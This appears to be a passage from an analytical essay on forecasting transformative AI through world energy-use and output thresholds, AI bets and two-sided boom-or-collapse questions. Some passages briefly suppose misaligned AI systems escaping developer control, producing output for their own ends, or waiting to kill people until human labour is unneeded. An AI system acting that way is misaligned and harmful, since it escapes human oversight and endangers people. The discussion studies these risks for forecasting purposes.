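A critic in the 2023 debate put the probability of a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years below 0.1 percent, noting that world energy use had risen only tenfold in the previous century and that its fastest doubling had taken about 18 years. A thousandfold rise over 20 years would require average growth of 41 percent a year. Another sceptic argued that AI has no hands, and that even if the Manhattan Project had begun with a complete blueprint for the atomic bomb, building it would still have taken about four years because the factories to make the materials did not exist.

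Defenders of the forecast answered that the critic was extrapolating from an economy run by people. They had in mind a million superintelligent systems directing a cooperative country, whose economy might grow at an unprecedented rate. One thought that large-scale fusion within five years of AGI was plausible if governments did not restrict growth. Another gave an example of fast growth in nature, pointing out that a population of fruit flies can double its mass in two days.

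History is strong evidence that human labour and management cannot produce such growth, but much weaker evidence about machines that need neither. The sceptics' point that some steps must happen in order still holds. A new type of power plant may need new tools, which need new factories, and even a brilliant designer cannot do these steps all at once. An industrial explosion would therefore probably rely on solar panels, gas turbines and converted car plants in its first years. The thousandfold forecast depends on growth being much faster in later years.

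### Sunlight and waste heat

One participant believed that Habryka had chosen a factor of 1,000 because the total sunlight that reaches Earth is close to 1,000 times human energy use. The ratio is actually about 8,400, since the planet intercepts about 173,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight and people use about 20.5 TW. Another commenter arrived at 2,000 from a source that seems to have divided by four twice when averaging sunlight over the globe.

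The usable amount is much smaller. About half of the intercepted sunlight reaches the surface, and ordinary panels convert about a fifth of what they receive. Panels covering the entire planet, oceans included, would supply about 800 times today's energy use, and panels covering a tenth of the land would supply about 24 times. The world could meet the 30 percent test a dozen years in a row before passing 24 times today's use, but a thousandfold rise on Earth would need much better panels over most of the surface or a different source.

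The critic calculated that known fossil fuel reserves would last 250 years at the present rate of consumption, but only three months at a thousand times that rate. The 250-year figure seems to be the sum of the separate lifetimes of oil, gas and coal. Together, the three fuels could meet the world's present energy use for perhaps 70 years, or a thousand times that use for less than a month.

Fusion would avoid the fuel problem but would still warm the Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A thousandfold rise in energy use would release about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with a warming effect of about 3 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added so far. That would warm the surface by about 11 °C, ignoring feedbacks such as melting ice. Heat from fusion would match the warming effect of those gases at about 75 times present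 energy use, a level reached in just over six years if energy use doubled every year along with the economy. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since the surface would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

A thousandfold rise would therefore probably have to happen mostly in space. Panels in orbit that converted 30 percent of the sunlight would need an area of about 50 million square kilometres, equal to a third of the Earth's land area. Habryka's question covers energy use by humanity or its descendants anywhere, but national energy accounts don't include energy used in space, so the public series might level off while total energy use kept growing.

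### Five years after AGI

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much smaller rise. Their median forecast for energy use five years after AGI is 422,000 TWh, which implies growth of about 19 percent a year from today's level. The median has barely moved as the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 28. If consumption grew by 1.7 percent a year until AGI arrived in 2030, it would be 198,000 TWh by then, and would need to grow by an average of only 16.3 percent a year to reach the median. The question is due to resolve on 1 January 2036, so it can resolve on time only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030.

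Kokotajlo's original dates put the thousandfold rise four years after AGI, so energy use in the fifth year would be at least 180 million TWh, more than 400 times the Metaculus median. If energy use grew 19 percent a year, a thousandfold rise would take 40 years. Kokotajlo has since moved the median date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2029, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview. If building the robot economy still took three years, the thousandfold rise would be complete by about 2032, and energy use in 2027 would still not help predict it.

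## The Caplan–Karnofsky bet and thresholds that count both boom and collapse

According to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. The 30 percent test suits this view poorly because energy use can meet it only by rising. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

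Caplan and Karnofsky bet on the size of the change, whatever its direction. Traders make a similar bet when they buy a straddle, a pair of options that pays out if a share price moves a lot in either direction.

### Feast or famine

Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product (GWP) in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices, and the loser has three months after a clear result to pay and publicly concede. Caplan is the judge, but Karnofsky only needs him to find it plausible that GWP reached one of the thresholds.

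The bet's terms refer to what output "conceptually" was, and Caplan will try to count "weird" production that official statistics leave out, such as things that autonomous AI systems build in outer space. Karnofsky had in mind misaligned AI systems that produce huge amounts for their own purposes, without enriching people or attacking them. If they produced enough, Karnofsky would win on the boom side of the bet.

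Fourfold growth in 20 years is an average of 7.2 percent a year, more than twice the usual pace but far below the 30 percent in Barnett's definition. Karnofsky would win the bet if the economy grew by 8 percent every year, though that growth would never meet Barnett's output clause. A single year of 30 percent growth among ordinary years would meet the clause, but output after 20 years would be only about 2.3 times its 2024 level.

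The famine limit is fixed at half of 2024 output, so it gets harder to reach as output grows. If output grows by 3 percent a year, it would have to fall by 58 percent from its 2030 level to reach the limit, or by 71 percent from its 2043 level. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in human history.

A bet at five-to-one odds breaks even if the chance of winning is one in six. One reader of the bet put Karnofsky's chances closer to 10 percent, and thought much of that was the risk of a war that might have little to do with AI.

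Karnofsky needs a probability of winning somewhat above one in six to profit on average, because the stakes are void if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled. Backup judges would still name a winner, but nobody would pay. This clause hurts Karnofsky because deaths in a catastrophe would cancel only his wins, while ordinary deaths cancel his wins and losses alike. Suppose the chance of a feast is 12 percent, the chance of a famine 6 percent and the chance of neither 82 percent. Without the clause, Karnofsky would gain $80 on average (0.18 × $5,000 − 0.82 × $1,000). With it, he would lose $70 on average if half of the famines killed one of the two men.

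Bets on catastrophe alone are even harder to settle. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him an inflation-adjusted $200 in 2030 unless AI has ended the world. A commenter on Econlib (2017) noted that the value of the bet also depends on real interest rates and on whether the parties or their estates remember to settle.

Readers of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* discussed how to guarantee payment. One would consider betting up to $10,000 on survival if the other side pledged an asset such as a building, and another asked whether a bet could be reliably secured against a house. A reader of *AI Doom Markets*, a list of prediction markets on such questions, compared the prices to opinion polls weighted by play money, because in many of the markets people who bet on catastrophe could never enjoy their winnings. A halving of world output would probably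 leave someone to pay and someone to collect, so it is a more practical threshold for a bet than extinction.

### A two-sided rule for energy

A two-sided threshold for energy use would likewise count a large enough move in either direction. No forecasting site seems to have such a question. The Metaculus question with a median of 2082 counts only rises. Two other questions come closer because their answers are numbers, so the forecasts include the chance of a collapse.

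The clearer example is Metaculus' *What will be global direct primary energy consumption (in terawatt-hours) in 2100?* (2021), where the median of 14 forecasters is 1.09 million TWh. That is about six times today's level and would take average growth of 2.4 percent a year. But the forecasters also give a 13 percent chance that consumption will be below 10,000 TWh, less than the world used in 1890, and only a 12 percent chance that it will be between 10,000 and 295,000 TWh. The median alone does not show that they think a near-total collapse is about as likely as the whole range from a partial collapse to slow growth.

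Metaculus forecasters give only a 0.5 percent chance that world energy consumption will be below 50,000 TWh five years after AGI, which would be a fall of more than 70 percent from today. This doesn't contradict the 13 percent forecast, which covers every possible disaster until 2100 rather than only the first few years after AGI. Both groups of forecasters are small, so a single pessimist could have raised the 13 percent considerably. Forecasters also have little incentive to allow for extinction, since nobody would be left to score them.

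A two-sided energy question could have two clauses:

- **Boom.** World primary energy consumption meets the usual 30 percent test.
- **Collapse.** Consumption in some year is below 70 percent of the highest total in the three years before it.

The collapse clause needs the three-year limit because a slow decline could otherwise add up to 30 percent. Britain's energy use fell by about 28 percent between 2000 and 2024 without any disaster. World energy use could decline similarly if people replaced engines and boilers with electric machines and the economy grew slowly. With the limit, consumption would have to fall by an average of more than 11 percent a year for three years, or faster over a shorter period. The pandemic slump was less than half as steep. The boom clause needs no time limit because each year of slow growth raises the peak against which the next year's consumption is measured.

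Karnofsky's limits could also be applied to world energy consumption. Four times the 2024 level would be more than 700,000 TWh, and half the 2024 level would be about 90,000 TWh, roughly what the world used around 1980. Energy use has not quadrupled or halved over any 20-year period since 1800. Even from 1950 to 1970, it grew only about 2.4-fold.

The fourfold limit would detect some booms that the 30 percent test misses. If growth leveled off at 15 percent from 2029, as in the earlier case, energy use would reach four times its 2024 level in 2037. But the fourfold limit would detect a faster boom later than the 30 percent test would. If growth reached 30 percent in 2030 and stayed there, energy use would not quadruple until 2034.

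### What could cut energy use by 30 percent

The world's slumps in 2009 and 2020 were far too small to meet the collapse clause. The table shows roughly how much worse a disaster would have to be, assuming energy use falls in proportion to output or population.

| Cause | What a 30 percent fall would take | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | A slump twice as deep as that of 1929–32, when world output fell by about 15 percent | None, unless a crash in AI investment started it |
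| Pandemic | About 2.5 billion deaths, or far more disruption than in 2020 | None if the disease is natural, but people could use AI to design one |
| Nuclear war | China and the United States each losing 70 percent of their energy use, with no change elsewhere | None in itself, but rivalry over AI or a military AI system could help to start it |
| AI catastrophe | AI systems disabling power grids across several continents, or killing people on the scale of the pandemic above | The direct cause |

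Only the last row involves AI by definition. AI could contribute to any of the other three, but energy statistics would not show whether it did. A question about AI would therefore need a judge, as the Caplan–Karnofsky bet does.

The question would also need a rule for missing data, since omitting China's figures alone would lower the reported total almost enough to meet the collapse clause. After a severe disaster, there might be no published total. The question could count a long gap in publication as a collapse, but then a budget cut at the Energy Institute could be mistaken for one. Letting the judge use other evidence, such as satellite images of city lights, would be safer.

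### What a combined forecast hides

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to an energy boom, 3 percent to a collapse caused by AI and 2 percent to a collapse with some other cause. If only one of the three can happen, the forecast for the two-sided question is 15 percent.

A month later the forecast has risen to 20 percent. The table shows three kinds of news that could have caused the rise, and a fourth case in which the forecast does not change.

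| News | Boom | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe | Two-sided forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 10% | 3% | 2% | 15% |
| Robots learn to build factories | 15% | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | 10% | 8% | 2% | 20% |
| Two nuclear powers prepare for war | 10% | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| Robots disappoint and an AI system escapes | 5% | 8% | 2% | 15% |

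Someone who sees only the last column can't tell whether a boom or a war is more likely. In the bottom row, the chance of an AI catastrophe has nearly tripled, but the combined forecast is unchanged.

Splitting the question into its two clauses solves part of the problem. If robots learn to build factories, the boom forecast rises from 10 to 15 percent and the collapse forecast stays at 5 percent. But an escaped AI system and preparations for nuclear war both raise the collapse forecast to 10 percent. To tell these two cases apart, forecasters need another question about whether AI caused the collapse. Forecasters can then add the probabilities of a boom, an AI-caused collapse and a collapse from other causes to get the combined probability, which isn't enough to work out the three separately.

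### Booms that leave people worse off

A one-sided threshold has the same fault, because an energy boom can also be good or bad for people. In the example, the 10 percent chance of a boom might include 7 percentage points for futures in which people prosper and 3 for futures in which machines expand after humans have lost control. If the boom forecast rises to 15 percent, the extra 5 points could come from either kind of future.

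One commenter on the 2023 timelines debate expected superintelligence, the death of all humans and near-complete automation to come at about the same time, probably in that order, with massive increases in energy use soon afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that AI systems with hostile goals would plausibly wait to kill people until machines had made human workers unnecessary. In what Barnett describes as the most likely path to disaster, AI first automates nearly all production over one to ten years and speeds up growth at least tenfold. The energy boom follows the deaths in the commenter's scenario but could begin before them in the other two.

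An energy boom could also benefit people at first and harm them later. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a future in which each person can afford the equivalent of hundreds of machine workers. If that economy kept growing on Earth, its waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable for people and other animals, which would push companies to move their computers and factories into space. Energy consumption would pass the threshold long before anyone knew whether the companies had moved in time.

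Forecasters disagree even about whether a boom should raise or lower concern about AI. In a 2023 exchange between people who were very worried about AI and people who were not, participants considered a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent. One worried participant said that if humanity survived such a year, the chance of an AI catastrophe would fall to perhaps 25 percent, because the most dangerous systems would probably already exist and would not have killed everyone. A sceptic thought that very high growth might mean that AI had gained a lot of influence and that controls would be inadequate.

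The probability of no boom also covers very different outcomes. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, using the same 130 percent threshold for GWP as Barnett. The other half includes both an uneventful century and a catastrophe that prevents the boom. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, the economist Growiec calls transformative AI a filter, after which civilisation will either grow much faster or vanish. If it vanished before growing, the output and energy tests would give the same result as if AI were unimportant.

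### Barnett's population clause

Barnett's population clause deals with part of this problem, because a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone counts even if energy use never rises. But the limit of one billion survivors is so low that a disaster could kill seven billion people without reaching it. A less extreme test would count any fall in world population, which would be a drastic event while the population still grows by around 70 million a year. When Grilo asked Kokotajlo in early 2025 how likely a fall was between mid-2026 and mid-2027, Kokotajlo guessed about 5 percent. Such a test will eventually give false alarms, though, because birth rates are falling and the population will probably shrink later this century without any disaster.

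The clause also can't detect a loss of control that leaves people alive. If machines ran the world and eight billion people had no say, the population figures would look normal. A forecast such as Barnett's 47 percent chance of TAI before 2043 combines booms and mass death in one number, as the two-sided example does.

Population and energy figures are more useful side by side than combined. If energy use grew by 30 percent while the population stayed level, people would at least have survived the boom so far. If energy use soared while the population collapsed, any survivors could conclude that machines were probably using the energy for something other than human needs.

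### Recovery after a collapse

A test that counts both rises and falls has to account for recoveries, because a fall makes the next rise look larger. After a 30 percent fall, returning to the old level takes a 43 percent rise (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The example below compares two ways of measuring the same slump.

| Year | Energy use | Change from the previous year | Change from the earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
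| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 70 | −30% | −30% |
| 3 | 100 | +43% | 0% |
| 4 | 102 | +2% | +2% |

If a question used the third column, a single disaster would count as a collapse followed by a boom. The peak-relative rule in the fourth column would not count the recovery as a boom.

The bet that MacAskill's group made with Moll and Ho in August 2026 uses this rule. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* says the rule is meant to exclude "recession rebound" effects such as the bounce after the pandemic. Moll posted the clause on X the day after MacAskill first proposed terms. The rule matters because the bet's threshold is only 15 percent. In the second quarter of 2021, American GDP per person was about 12 percent higher than a year earlier, but at most about 2 percent above its pre-pandemic peak. A somewhat deeper lockdown could have pushed the yearly figure past 15 percent without AI.

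The agreement consists of three bets. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. No money is in escrow, so payment depends on the parties' reputations. If American GDP per person passes the threshold, the bet settles as soon as the official figures appear, and Moll will pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Alex Tabarrok, an economist and Caplan's first choice of backup judge, sided with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) but thought neither side was bluffing.

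The Caplan–Karnofsky bet excludes recoveries by comparing every year with 2024, so a slump doesn't make the threshold for a boom easier to reach. The AI researcher Paul Christiano once suggested relying on judgement instead. He offered Yudkowsky a bet on four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045, which would count only if both of them felt that automation had caused the growth, rather than something like a recovery from a pandemic.

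The peak-relative rule delays the detection of a boom that starts from a slump. Suppose energy use falls from 100 to 70 and AI then makes it grow by 35 percent a year. It reaches 94.5 in the first year, still below the old peak, and 127.6 in the second, 27.6 percent above it. Energy use passes the 30 percent threshold only in the third year, two years later than under a test that compares each year with the one before.

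### Two-sided tests as measures of disruption

Two-sided tests are most useful for finding out who expects AI to matter at all. A sceptic who thinks AI is mostly hype might give a 2 percent chance to an energy boom and a 2 percent chance to a collapse from war or disease. A pessimist who thinks AI will probably kill everyone before it has time to transform the economy might give 3 percent to a boom and 50 percent to a collapse. The two would seem to agree if asked only about a boom, but would answer 4 and 53 percent if asked about the chance of either a boom or a collapse.

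A two-sided test also misses fewer of the futures in which AI transforms the world. In the earlier example, AI causes a boom in 10 futures out of 100 and a catastrophe in 3. If AI causes every boom, the one-sided test detects 10 of these 13 futures and gives no false alarms. The two-sided test detects all 13 but gives 2 false alarms from other catastrophes. Someone who knew only that the two-sided test had fired could be 87 percent sure that AI was responsible.

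These figures leave out transformations that hardly change energy use, which both tests would miss. They also depend on AI catastrophes being at least as common as other disasters of the same size. If the chance of a nuclear war or pandemic large enough to meet the collapse clause were 10 percent instead of 2, the two-sided test would be met in 23 out of 100 futures, only 13 of them because of AI.
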